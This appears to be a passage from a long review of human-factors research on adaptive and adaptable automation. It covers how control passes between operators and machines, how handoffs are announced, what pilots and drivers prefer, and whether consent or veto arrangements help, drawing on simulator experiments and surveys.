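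A better test is to vary both the stage and who decides in the same experiment. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) did this with a computer that either suggested changes or imposed them. Both the stage and the computer's authority affected performance, but there was no evidence that the effect of one depended on the other. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the stage explains the disagreements, because with just 40 people divided between four stages and a manual group, the experiment could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

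## How should a system announce that control is changing?

People can miss a change of control even when the system announces it with several cues, as many did in Rowan's third experiment. Because adding cues is not enough, designers also have to decide when to give the message, whether people should see or hear it, how much it should explain, and how polite or insistent it should be.

In the earlier example of an automation surprise, a pilot reading a chart missed the light that signalled a handback. A spoken message is harder to miss, but it may drown out an air traffic controller. The single word "manual" is quick to understand but leaves out the reason for the change. An alarm that repeats until the pilot presses a button gets a response, but it interrupts whatever the pilot is doing.

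Much of the evidence on these choices comes from radio messages, advice and feedback, so applying it to changes of control takes some guesswork.

### When to interrupt

In *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012) tested a wearable system that estimates a soldier's workload from brain and heart signals and uses the estimate to time interruptions. When workload is high, the system sends low-priority radio messages to a handheld screen as text and plays a louder tone before high-priority ones.

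Eight men with no military experience walked around a field, each playing a platoon leader. They kept count of the civilians and soldiers reported to them, ordered squads forward at the right time, and solved arithmetic problems on a handheld screen. In the busy trials they received almost nine messages a minute, including low-priority ones about the wider mission.

In those trials, the system made participants' counts and orders significantly more accurate. They also responded to the arithmetic alerts in 3.8 seconds instead of 8.6, though this difference was not significant. But their score on questions about the low-priority messages fell from 30% to zero, because they ignored the texts.

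Dorneich and colleagues report the fall to zero as significant, but it is less certain than that suggests because they had data from only five people. With so few, chance alone would move all five scores in the same direction about one time in 16.

The experiment supports holding back minor messages when people are busy. It doesn't show that a system needs brain signals to choose the moment, because it didn't test a system that sent every minor message to the screen. The louder tone may also have contributed to the improvement.

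A message about who is in control is always important, so a system can safely delay it only if it also delays the change. The system can usually delay both when it is returning a task to a busy person. Delaying makes less sense when the system is taking a task away, because the person needs the relief immediately.

### Sight or sound

The same experiment suggests that busy people may not read text. Participants could look at the deferred messages at any time, but text attracted less attention than a voice on the radio. If a system announces a handback only on a screen, the person may leave the message for later without realising that nobody is steering.

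The audible alert in Taylor's robot experiment seemed to add to people's effort and time pressure. A sound also doesn't last, so someone who mishears it needs another way to check who is in control.

It therefore seems sensible to get the person's attention with a sound and use a display that stays on afterwards. In their drone and robot experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues announced every takeover with both speech and text, so the results can't show how much the announcements helped.

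### How much to explain

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) studied explanations of a program's advice. Students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 150 missions, with a recommendation from a program that was right 80% of the time. A short explanation showed how much weight the program gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. A full explanation also showed which vehicle the program rated better on each factor and how it had calculated the scores.

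The researchers combined the results of six of their experiments with this kind of task. On average, the full explanation led to more accurate use of the advice, faster decisions, a lower workload and more trust. Accuracy improved because people accepted good advice more often. They did not get better at rejecting bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the program in general.

Two of the six experiments also tested letting people choose how much explanation they saw, on the theory that people who ask for an explanation are more likely to read it carefully. In the first, 73 students chose before each mission and picked the full explanation 39% of the time, usually for missions they expected to be harder. In the second, 88 students saw the short explanation and could click for the full one at any time, which they did on 43% of missions.

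In both experiments, people used the advice no more accurately when they could choose the setting than when it was fixed. About a fifth of the students never asked for the full explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may be poor at judging how difficult a mission is or how well they are doing. Operators face the same problem when they decide whether to call on automation.

But the choice may also have been of little use. In the first experiment, people told good advice from bad no better with the full explanation than with the short one, so asking for it at the right moment could hardly have helped. In the second, the full explanation seemed to help more, but the overall difference between the three settings was not quite statistically significant.

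In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) used a similar task and found that explaining the program's advice made people use it more accurately, but showing how confident the program was did not.

Explanations don't always reduce workload. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues found in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* that displays explaining what the automation was doing and why increased the workload of Army aviators. The likely reason for the difference is that the students made one decision at a time, and the explanation saved them some calculation. The aviators were doing several tasks at once in a version of the MATB, so the explanation gave them one more thing to read.

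A pilot who has just regained the steering is in a position more like the aviators', so the first message should probably give only what the pilot needs to act on, such as "You have altitude control", with the reason given later.

### Patient and interruptive automation

In Miller's work on "human-machine etiquette", etiquette means the roles and behavior that people expect from each other in a shared setting. It therefore covers when a system interrupts as well as how it words its messages.

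In 2004, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller tested automation etiquette with 16 people, some of them pilots, who used an automated aid to diagnose simulated aircraft engine faults. The aid was either patient or interruptive, and either 60% or 80% reliable. *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (Guyton, 2021) reports that people performed better with the patient aid and trusted it more. They did nearly as well with a patient, 60% reliable aid as with an interruptive, 80% reliable one.

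Stopping the less reliable aid from interrupting improved performance almost as much as making the interruptive aid more reliable. This is a large effect for a change in communication style, but the averages came from only 16 people, so they could be close even if the two changes aren't equally effective. The benefit may also have had little to do with courtesy, since people find it easier to diagnose a fault when nothing interrupts them.

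Guyton's own experiment varied the wording of feedback without adding interruptions. In an online task, 208 students matched taxis with customers or friendly military units with enemy ones, using an aid that was again 60% or 80% reliable. After each decision, they received polite or rude feedback. The polite messages contained apologies for bad news and encouragement, while the rude ones contained blame for mistakes, such as "you cost the company the fare".

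In the taxi task, students who received rude feedback made the right match 68.9% of the time, compared with 64.3% for those who received polite feedback. In the military task, the wording made no significant difference. Across both tasks, accuracy was 67.2% with the more reliable aid and 64.8% with the less reliable one. Rude feedback therefore improved accuracy more in the taxi task than higher reliability did across both tasks.

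The rude feedback also showed mistakes in red with exclamation marks, whereas the polite feedback did not colour them. Students may have done better with the rude feedback because it made their mistakes easier to notice. The evidence is also weaker than the number of students suggests, because the analysis appears to have counted each student's four blocks of trials as separate observations.

The two experiments give designers more reason to avoid badly timed interruptions than to add apologies and encouragement, but neither tested announcements that control is changing.

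### Can polite automation earn too much trust?

If patience makes people trust an aid more without making it more accurate, they may accept advice they should reject. This could happen even if average performance improves, because they may also accept more good advice.

Whether this does harm depends partly on how reliable the advice is. Suppose that a fraction *r* of the advice is correct, and that a friendlier or fuller message raises acceptance of correct advice by *a* percentage points and of incorrect advice by *b* points. If there are only two options, people make more correct decisions when

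*r* × *a* > (1 − *r*) × *b*

In the first experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, people accepted correct advice 88% of the time with the short explanation and 92% with the full one, a gain of four points. If the advice is 80% reliable, accepting 16 points more of the incorrect advice would cancel that gain, but if it is 60% reliable, six points would be enough. The more often an aid is wrong, the smaller the rise in accepted bad advice needed to cancel the benefit of a more persuasive explanation, and the rise needed is smaller still if accepting bad advice does more damage than rejecting good advice.

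Impolite machines can also lead people to rely on them too much. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), the published version of Guyton's study, reports that bad etiquette could increase both reliance on the aid and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. This improved performance when the aid was most capable, but people also reported a higher workload and less confidence in themselves.

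Guyton's thesis describes the polite group as more trusting in some respects, but overall the group scored higher on only one of four questions. That question asked how confident participants were that they could perform successfully without the aid, so it measured self-confidence more than trust in the machine. People who are repeatedly blamed for mistakes may start to doubt their own judgment and rely on the aid instead.

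The best way to test for excessive trust is to include errors. An experimenter could occasionally leave out the announcement that control is changing, or announce that automation has started when it hasn't, and measure how long people take to notice. People who have learned to rely on clear announcements may stop checking the display, which would make a missing announcement more dangerous.

### Recommended but not tested separately

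Miller recommends that automation declare its intentions, based on experience with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a cockpit aid for helicopters. Pilots found that early versions offered help far more readily than necessary. Miller's team noticed that pilots spent nearly a third of their time discussing plans and intentions with each other, so the team added a simple interface that showed what the aid intended to do and let pilots instruct it. Miller reports that this seems to have improved performance, and acceptance even more. But since the interface gave pilots both information and control, the improvement can't be credited to the announcements alone.

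Vogl and colleagues recommend giving explanations only on demand or in selected phases of flight. Their experiment compared displays with and without explanations, so it supports leaving explanations out when pilots are busy, but it didn't test whether pilots would ask for them at the right times. The students' results give some reason for caution, because being able to choose didn't make them more accurate and raised their workload in the first of the two experiments.

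Dorneich and colleagues' system went back to normal radio messages only after workload had fallen and the person had read the deferred texts and pressed a button to confirm it. They wanted to avoid confusing people by switching back and forth, and to make sure that nobody heard a message without the earlier ones needed to understand it. A system could wait for a similar confirmation before returning the steering to a driver. However, they did not compare this rule with an automatic return, and the automation would have to be able to keep steering or stop the car safely if the driver never pressed the button.

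## Which arrangement do operators prefer?

In surveys, people usually say they want the final say over what a machine does, but they make exceptions when they are busy or when little is at stake. When 24 drivers tried both kinds of switching in a simulator, they were split almost evenly over whether they or the car should do it. These preferences don't show which arrangement is better, because people may prefer one that makes their work harder or gives them less control than they think.

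### Preference, perceived control, trust and use

Preference is the arrangement people would choose, and perceived control is how much they feel they determine what happens. Trust is how well they expect the machine to do the job, and use is how much they rely on it.

Suppose a pilot can turn automatic steering on and off with a button. The pilot would rather steer by hand, but trusts the automation to hold a steadier course and uses it for most of the flight because there is so much else to do. The button makes the pilot feel in control, but the pilot has never discovered that it doesn't work during steep turns. A researcher who only counted the minutes of automatic steering would wrongly conclude that the pilot prefers automation, and one who only asked about control would overestimate how much the pilot has.

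In the simulated pasteurisation plant, people's use of the automation did not match their trust in it. According to *Understanding Is Key*, an analysis of trust in a real automated system, people turned to the plant's automation when they could no longer manage by hand, such as during faults, even though it was unreliable. To distinguish factors like these, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) proposes measuring each separately. People rate how much they feel in charge of a robot, the length of the robot's path measures how well they perform, and a dial lets them choose how much the robot helps.

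### Who should change the steering?

*Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* (Melman, Weijerman and colleagues, 2022) tested preference and performance with a car that had adjustable steering sensitivity. The experiment varied whether the driver or the vehicle started each change, though this wasn't adaptive automation in the strict sense because the driver steered throughout.

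The 24 participants were mostly male students, aged 22 to 30. They drove the same 14.3-kilometre road four times at a fixed 100 kilometres per hour. They first wove between slower cars, then followed an empty straight road, then drove through curves. In the low setting, they had to turn the steering wheel 25 degrees to turn the front wheels one degree. In the high setting, 12.5 degrees was enough.

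One drive used the low setting throughout and another used the high setting. In a third, the car switched by itself at fixed places, changing to high when the traffic became dense, back to low when it thinned out, and to high again 100 metres before the first curve. In the fourth, people switched by pressing buttons behind the wheel. An arrow on the dashboard prompted them to switch at the same places, though they could ignore it, so this condition combined free choice with prompting.

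As expected, driving took less effort with the high setting in the curves and with the low setting on the straight. People also kept to their lane better when either they or the car could switch settings than when they were stuck with the wrong one.

In the curves, drivers reported less effort and kept to their lane better when the car changed the steering than when they changed it themselves. Reported effort did not differ significantly during overtaking, perhaps because the car changed the steering while drivers were still weaving through traffic. NASA-TLX scores for the whole drive were lowest when the car changed the steering, but not significantly so.

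Melman and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference in the curves. Some drivers were in the wrong setting part of the time, including one who drove every curve in low. The others had to spend some effort deciding when to switch. Drivers switched 5.5 times on average, while the car switched three times. But about ten drivers changed to high before the arrow appeared, so they could judge for themselves when high was needed.

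After the four drives, participants ranked the arrangements from best to worst.

| Rank | Car switches | Driver switches |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 9 |
| Second | 2 | 11 |
| Third or fourth | 10 | 4 |

The other three participants ranked a fixed setting first. When the researchers asked directly who should do the switching, 11 people chose the car and 13 chose themselves, too close to distinguish from an even split. Since 12 had ranked switching by the car first, at least one person contradicted their own ranking.

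People either liked or disliked having the car switch settings itself, but hardly anyone objected strongly to the button. A manufacturer would please the most people with automatic switching but annoy the fewest with the button. The button has broad appeal partly because people who like a fixed setting can leave it alone. Those who ranked the fixed low setting more highly tended to choose low when they had the button.

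The drivers who disliked the automatic version may have found it unpredictable or resented having no choice. Melman and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people rated machine-initiated changes poorly because the triggers seemed confusing or inappropriate. When they could set the level of automation themselves, they often chose the highest one. They were apparently happy to give up the work as long as they could decide when. A better trigger might have satisfied some of them.

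### What people say they want

Airline pilots usually prefer automation that needs their consent before it acts. Olson and Sarter (2000), in *Automation management strategies*, surveyed 206 pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. Management by exception is close to a veto, since the automation can start an action on its own and the pilot steps in if necessary. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they cited most often was control.

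However, they moved towards management by exception when they imagined a high workload, severe time pressure or a task that was not critical. This gives some support to Rouse's argument that the aid should start the changes when people are overloaded, since the people who would be overloaded partly agree. It doesn't settle what should happen in an emergency, when the pilot's workload favours management by exception but the critical task counts against it.

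Drivers make similar distinctions. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026) asked 126 people, nearly all living in Germany, how much a car should do by itself for each of 14 functions. Participants could choose more than one arrangement per function, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Arrangement | Share of answers that included it |
|---|---|
| The person does it without help | 33% |
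| The person does it with suggestions from the system | 26% |
| The system does it if the person approves | 30% |
| The system does it unless the person vetoes it | 15% |
| The system does it alone | 14% |

People chose approval about twice as often as a veto, and they chose a veto only slightly more often than full autonomy. They may have felt that a veto is little use to someone who is watching the road and could miss the announcement.

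Participants tended to want the car to have less autonomy over functions that they thought could endanger them, embarrass them or expose private information, and more over functions that could make them safer. Danger did not fully explain their preferences, since on average they were more willing to let the car overtake than to let it change the song or start a film. They were most willing to let it handle weather updates and interior lighting alone.

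These surveys mostly concern whether a machine may carry out an action, rather than whether it may change who does a job. In *Adapt and Overcome*, Hauptman and colleagues (2023) came closer to the second question by asking 103 people about an AI teammate that changes its own level of autonomy. They used a factorial survey, in which researchers vary the details of short scenarios to see which ones affect people's judgments. Each participant considered ten scenarios about a team responding to incidents such as cyberattacks, and 22 also gave interviews.

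The researchers concluded that the AI's level of autonomy could change with each phase of the team's work, depending on how predictable the phase is and how closely it follows a formal procedure. They also considered it vital that the AI adapt during the work, much as a human colleague would. Hauptman (2025) cites the study in *A Human-AI Teaming Approach to Closing the Talent Gap in Critical Infrastructure* for the point that an AI can add to people's workload and stress by needing too much oversight or by behaving unexpectedly.

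Tying autonomy to phases of work could avoid both problems, because the AI wouldn't have to ask each time and everyone would know when to expect a change. But the participants were judging an imaginary AI teammate whose decisions never interrupted them, which makes it easy to favor one that adapts by itself.

People may also like a mixture of adaptive and adaptable automation. In *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning* (2026), 25 people reviewed three designs for a chatbot that gives students emotional support. Eleven preferred a version in which the system makes suggestions and the user keeps control, eight one that adapts by itself, and six one that the user adjusts. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

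### When pilots approve the wrong thing

Pilots prefer management by consent because it gives them control, but they control the outcome only if they understand what they are approving. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions, and each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have caught.

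The conflicts were of two kinds, which Olson and Sarter (1999) define in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, an account of the same research. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, as when a controller tells the pilot of an aircraft at 10,000 feet to descend to 12,000. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is reasonable, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the instruction in an undesirable way.

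A change of runway can cause an implementation conflict. When a pilot enters a new runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the descent, which the pilot did not agree to. They do this on the assumption that the aircraft will now approach from another direction. If the new runway is right beside the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to obey those limits.

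The pilots often failed to notice conflicts and so let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They did worse with implementation conflicts than with goal conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback and the difficulty of predicting what the automation would do. For example, a pilot who checks only the new runway will find it correct and have no reason to look for a deletion.

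Olson (2000) reports in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened one page containing the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. When the system loaded controllers' instructions into the flight computer automatically, pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, some pilots tried to diagnose an autopilot fault.

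Trust had a more complicated effect. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), the dissertation behind the experiment, found that pilots who highly trusted air traffic control were worse at detecting conflicts, which makes sense if they assumed the instructions were correct. But low trust in the automation was also linked to poor detection, although one would expect suspicious pilots to check more carefully. Perhaps pilots who distrust automation use it less and so are less able to predict what it will do.

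This experiment shows that pilots can get the arrangement they prefer and feel in control without having informed control. It doesn't show that consent is worse than the alternatives. A pilot who misses a problem when asked for approval might also miss it when given only a few seconds to object, and would have no chance to prevent it under full automation.

### Responsibility without authority

Operators may have practical reasons for wanting control. Olson uses the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for the position of pilots who are legally and morally responsible for a flight but can't override the automation. If pilots can't stop an action once it has started, they have to foresee every situation in which it would be wrong. Olson argues that this is impossible, because the automation is complex, circumstances change and equipment fails. Designers can't foresee every situation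 either.

Operators can lose authority over automation in less obvious ways than being locked out of a control. Olson describes a flight-planning aid that sometimes failed to consider where bad weather was heading. Its suggestions were so hard to evaluate that pilots often followed the risky ones that resulted. He also cites a study in which over 75% of pilots' problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming the system rather than taking manual control.

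In 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots tried to continue the landing while the autopilot acted to raise the nose, and in that design they couldn't override the autopilot by pushing on the control column. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The pilots could have disconnected the autopilot, but they didn't understand what it was doing. More authority to override the autopilot might have saved them, as might a clearer display of its mode.

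The argument from responsibility combines a claim about safety with one about fairness. The safety claim, which experiments can test, is that separating responsibility from authority leads to worse results. The fairness claim is that it is wrong to hold people responsible for what they couldn't prevent. On this view, a forced handoff harms operators even if nothing goes wrong, because it exposes them to a risk of blame they can't avoid. An employer or manufacturer could remove that unfairness by accepting responsibility for whatever the system does on its own authority, but this wouldn't make the system safer.

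The usual reply is that preference is a poor guide when it conflicts with safety or performance. More than half of Melman's drivers wanted to do the switching themselves, although drivers on average performed better in the curves when the car switched for them. The timing of the question matters too. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective Ratings* found that people's confidence in their accuracy predicted performance better when they rated it during a task than when they rated it afterwards. Melman's drivers also gave their rankings afterwards, at the end of the experiment.

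This reply is stronger when the operator's preference mainly affects the operator. Drivers who accept a little more effort to choose their own steering setting mostly affect their own comfort, as long as they stay in their lane. An airline pilot's preference also affects the passengers, who would presumably rather have the safer arrangement.

Sometimes giving the user control is also part of a machine's purpose. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), people with limited use of their arms rated how much automation they wanted in an assistive robot, from 0 (none) to 10 (complete autonomy). The most common answer was 5, and nobody favoured the highest levels, because they valued their independence. A robot that fetched a drink faster but left them nothing to decide would give them less of the independence they wanted.

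Designers also need to consider preferences because, as Melman and colleagues point out, a system that works perfectly is of no use if people refuse to use it. That is a reason to make a safe arrangement acceptable, perhaps by explaining what triggers it or letting people adjust it, but people's preference for an arrangement isn't evidence that it is safe.

### Personality, experience and time

Personality probably explains only part of the disagreement. The link between extraversion and high automation in Kidwell's drone experiment needs replication. Adaptable automation made Sauer's participants more self-confident, so their greater confidence was not a pre-existing personality trait.

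Zepf and colleagues found that about 20% of the variation in preferred autonomy came from differences between functions and another 20% from differences between people. The remaining 60% came from random noise and from individuals' preferences about particular functions. A trait that makes somebody want more automation for every function could therefore explain at most a fifth of the variation. One driver may let the car choose a parking space but not the music, and another may want the opposite, so a single setting for each person wouldn't work well.

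Experience doesn't steadily make people better at using the control they ask for. Olson reports that in the consent experiment, pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were the least likely to notice inappropriate behavior by the automation. He suggests that they had forgotten some of their training but didn't yet have enough experience to make up for it. This is plausible, but the experiment had only 30 pilots, so each experience group was small.

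Little is known about how preferences change with exposure. Each of Melman's drives lasted about nine minutes, after two minutes of practice, so some drivers may have rejected the automatic switching before they learned to anticipate it. Zepf and colleagues suggest that people may accept more autonomy once it has saved them time or effort, but their participants answered only once. Familiarity doesn't necessarily have that effect. The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey already worked with automation and still preferred to be asked, and 78% of them said it had surprised them at some point.

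## Can a right to consent or veto combine the advantages?

A system that asks before it changes who does what could, in principle, have the main advantages of both approaches. People wouldn't have to notice that they needed help, and nothing would change without their agreement. Two experiments give this idea some support. In one, people understood more when a computer suggested changes than when it imposed them, and in the other they performed better. But neither experiment included people who had to start the automation unprompted, so they can't show that being asked is better than having to start it themselves. The case for a veto is more speculative, because neither these experiments nor similar ones with robots let people block a change of control before it happened.

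### Who notices and who decides

In adaptable automation, the person has to notice that a change is needed and decide whether to make it, whereas adaptive automation that makes changes without asking does both itself. If the person has a right to consent or veto, the system detects the need for a change and the person decides whether it happens.

This should spare busy people the constant self-monitoring that probably made the button in the simplified cockpit so burdensome. But a pilot still has to read the prompt, judge whether the offer makes sense and respond, possibly at the worst moment.

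If the pilot doesn't respond to a proposed change, it goes ahead under a veto but not under consent. If pilots noticed every proposal and judged it correctly, the two arrangements would lead to the same changes, so the choice between them depends on the proposals that pilots miss and on the effort of responding.

Suppose a system proposes to take over the steering 100 times. Eighty of these takeovers would help and 20 would do harm. The pilot notices 70% of the helpful proposals and 70% of the harmful ones, and always correctly judges the ones they notice.

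| Arrangement | Helpful changes made | Harmful changes made | Responses from the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| Veto | 80 | 6 | 14 |
| Forced handoff | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Compared with consent, the veto leads to 24 more helpful changes and six more harmful ones, and the pilot has to respond only a quarter as often. Leaving aside the effort of responding, the veto is better unless a harmful change does more than four times as much harm as a helpful one does good. That threshold depends on how often the proposals are right and stays the same however many the pilot misses.

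Real pilots also misjudge proposals, as when they approved faulty instructions in Olson and Sarter's experiment. Requiring their consent would therefore let some harmful changes through as well.

The example covers only taking work away from the pilot. When a system proposes to hand the steering back, the pilot may be silent because they haven't noticed the proposal. Under a veto rule, the system would then hand it back anyway, leaving nobody steering. It might make sense to use a veto for taking work and consent for returning it.

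### Does good timing help?

A hybrid relies on the system to detect when a change is needed, which is the part of adaptive automation with the weakest support. In the brain-signal experiment and the Air Force's drone experiments, people did about as well when the changes were unrelated to their own state.

Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Brian Hilburn reported more encouraging results in the conference volume *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998). Twenty-four pilots did a version of the MATB for an hour. Steering was difficult for the first and last 20 minutes, to imitate take-off and landing, and easier in between. A computer monitored the engine gauges, but it was not fully reliable, so the pilots had to catch its failures.

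For one group of eight pilots, the computer held the altitude in both difficult periods, so they had to steer in only one dimension. In the easy period, they took over monitoring the gauges for ten minutes. A second group got help with steering when it was easy and monitored the gauges when steering was difficult. The third group had neither change.

The group whose help matched the demand did better than the other groups on all three tasks (steering, gauges and fuel) and reported a lower workload. The group with the reverse schedule did no better than the group with no changes.

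The well-timed group had help with steering for 40 minutes and the badly timed group for only 20, so part of the advantage may come from the amount of help. The experimenters also set the schedule in advance, so the experiment suggests what a system could achieve if it always detected high demand, but doesn't show that a system can detect it.

### Asking Army aviators

The Army experiment on explanatory displays also tested asking for consent first. Vogl and colleagues, in a report dated November 2025, tested 24 Army aviators who had flown about 2,590 hours on average. In their version of the MATB, the aviators responded to lights instead of gauges and also set radios as instructed.

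The researchers used a computer model, rather than bodily measurements, to estimate the workload for each of 192 combinations of task demands. During the session, the system tracked the estimate for the previous ten seconds and used the experiment's script of coming events to project it five seconds ahead. When workload passed an upper limit, the system chose the job whose automation would reduce workload the most. When workload fell below a lower limit, it chose a job to give back to the person.

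With forced handoffs, the system then made the change, and the aviator could not prevent or reverse it. With voluntary handoffs, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest automating the job or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided whether to flip it. Strictly speaking, this is a prompt rather than consent, because the aviator has to make the change, but flipping a switch takes little more effort than agreeing to a request.

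The display was either sparse, with just the switches, or explanatory, with an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the limits. Each aviator spent ten minutes with each of the four combinations, in varying order. The researchers set the automation to score about 80% on most jobs, slightly better than a novice, so handing over everything wasn't always the best choice.

They then combined several measures of workload into one, and did the same for situation awareness and for trust. They report each effect size as η² (eta squared), which ranges from 0 to 1. Here η² is the share of the variation in a score explained by the difference between two conditions, after removing stable differences between people and the effects of the other conditions.

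| Combined measure | Voluntary compared with forced handoffs | Explanatory compared with sparse displays |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | No significant difference (η² = .07, p = .205) | Reported as higher (η² = .35, p = .002) |
| Situation awareness | Better (η² = .58, p < .001) | Reported as worse (η² = .29, p = .005) |
| Trust | Higher (η² = .34, p = .002) | No significant difference (η² = .11, p = .098) |

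An η² of .58 is very large. It means that the scores differed consistently between the two kinds of handoff, not that awareness improved by 58%.

### What the aviators were more aware of

The researchers tested awareness by freezing the simulation and asking questions at all three of Endsley's levels. These are the average scores out of 100.

| Level of awareness | Sparse, forced | Sparse, voluntary | Explanatory, forced | Explanatory, voluntary |
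|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 62 | 51 | 66 | 60 |
| Understanding | 70 | 85 | 57 | 82 |
| Foresight | 21 | 36 | 72 | 54 |

Voluntary handoffs greatly improved the aviators' understanding, significantly worsened their perception, and made no overall difference to their foresight. The aviators also looked back at the steering task less often with voluntary handoffs, which by the researchers' own reasoning is a sign of poorer awareness. The kind of handoff made no significant difference to how the aviators rated their own awareness.

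The improvement in understanding may be narrower than it sounds. One of the questions at that level asked which tasks had been automated during the previous round. This should be much easier to answer for people who switched the automation themselves than for people whose tasks were reassigned while they were doing something else. Knowing who is doing each task helps prevent mode errors, but it isn't the same as understanding the flight better. The lower perception scores may mean that dealing with the prompts drew attention away from the displays.

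The aviators also did far better on the radio task with voluntary handoffs, averaging 69 out of 100 compared with 44. They may have finished a radio call before they flipped a switch, whereas a forced handoff could interrupt them halfway through. Or they may have automated the radio at different times, or for longer, than the system did. A yoked condition would have helped separate these explanations.

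### Was it trust?

On the questionnaire, the aviators trusted the system about equally with either kind of handoff. They rated its performance at 4.2 out of 7 with voluntary handoffs and 4.0 with forced ones, but the difference was not significant.

The difference in the combined measure came mainly from eye tracking. The researchers interpreted less time looking at an automated task as a sign of more trust. Only the result for the fuel task was significant on its own, and only barely (p = .049). While the computer was managing the fuel, the aviators spent about 13% of their viewing time on that task when handoffs were voluntary and 26% when they were forced.

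People might look less for reasons other than trust. Aviators who have just flipped the fuel switch know that the computer has the task, but if the task can be reassigned at any moment, they have to look to find out who has it. Less checking also isn't necessarily good when the automation scores only 80%. Vogl and colleagues describe the result as better calibrated trust, but they would need to show that the aviators checked the automation more when it was more likely to be wrong.

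### Did being asked make them busier?

Aviators rated their workload at 60.8 on the NASA-TLX with voluntary handoffs and 61.6 with forced ones. Ratings every 30 seconds during the task, heart measurements and pupil size did not differ significantly either. In the button experiment, by contrast, having the button clearly raised workload. This difference fits the idea that responding to an offer is much less work than constantly watching for the moment to ask.

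That comparison is indirect because the two experiments used different people and tasks, and the aviators always had prompts. Sauer and colleagues compared prompts with free choice directly in 2011, but the only advantage they found came from requiring people to make a choice.

The average also hides large differences between aviators. When handoffs were voluntary, the model's estimates of workload varied at least five times as much between aviators as when handoffs were forced, presumably because some kept jobs that others handed over. People's use of adaptable automation varies in the same way.

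The prompts were also better timed than they would be in a real cockpit, where the system would not have advance information about the next five seconds. Pilots there would have good reason to refuse more prompts, and each refusal would take some effort without relieving them of any work.

### The result for explanations is doubtful

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the explanatory display made aviators worse at multitasking and at responding to the lights, but the averages in their report suggest the opposite. Aviators averaged 67 on the lights and 0.80 on multitasking with the explanatory display, compared with 65 and 0.63 with the sparse one. The researchers had reversed the signs of these scores so that a higher number would mean a higher workload, and they may then have mistaken high reversed scores for good performance.

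The results for foresight are also inconsistent. According to the text, the sparse display improved foresight, but the average scores were 63 with explanations and 29 without. Self-rated workload was almost the same with both displays. The display with explanations also let pilots adjust how the system made its decisions, so it gave them more control as well as more information.

In their 2024 review, Vogl and colleagues recommended that automation give pilots clear explanations, particularly during handoffs of control. After the experiment, they recommended sparse displays and voluntary handoffs as the default, with forced handoffs only in emergencies. The experiment reasonably supports the advice on handoffs, but the advice on displays needs a corrected analysis or a new experiment.

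### Suggestions in air traffic control

Clamann found an advantage for suggestions more than 20 years earlier, in the air traffic control experiment that also varied the stage of automation. The computer imposed changes in automation in one trial and suggested them in the other. The trigger was how well people monitored a gauge, which served as a measure of workload. David Kaber and Jennifer Riley also used this measure in a chapter of the volume edited by Scerbo and Mouloua.

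While the automation was on, people did significantly better at the traffic task if the computer had suggested the change. Clamann had expected suggestions to work badly for analysis and decisions, because accepting or refusing them would add to already demanding work, but the results did not support this.

But people who can refuse help may accept it mainly when it suits them, so the automated periods in the suggestion trial may have been easier. A fair comparison would also include what happened after people refused. Still, both this experiment and the Army experiment are evidence against the fear that asking permission would do more harm than making a change unasked.

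### When either side can take over

Robot experiments have tested an arrangement that is easy to confuse with a veto, in which the person can reverse the system's action but not block it beforehand. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019), a person either drove a distant robot with a joystick or clicked a destination on a map and let the robot drive itself there. Under human-initiative control, only the person could switch between these modes. Under mixed-initiative control, the system could also switch immediately, without asking, and the person could switch back.

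The system's trigger was slow progress. It compared the robot's speed towards its destination with the speed that a route planner considered ideal, using a map without unexpected obstacles. To ignore brief hesitations, it smoothed the shortfall with the formula

smoothed shortfall = 0.06 × current shortfall + 0.94 × previous smoothed shortfall

If a robot that has been keeping up suddenly stops, the current shortfall rises to its maximum of 0.1 metres per second. The smoothed shortfall then takes 20 updates to pass 0.07 metres per second, the threshold that best matched the moments when people switched in an earlier experiment.

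The first version switched whenever the shortfall passed this threshold, which happened far too often. The researchers replaced it with one that graded the shortfall as small, medium or large, with some overlap between the grades. It switched only if the shortfall was large and the robot wasn't reversing, since a driver who is reversing is probably getting out of a tight spot. An alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen announced each switch.

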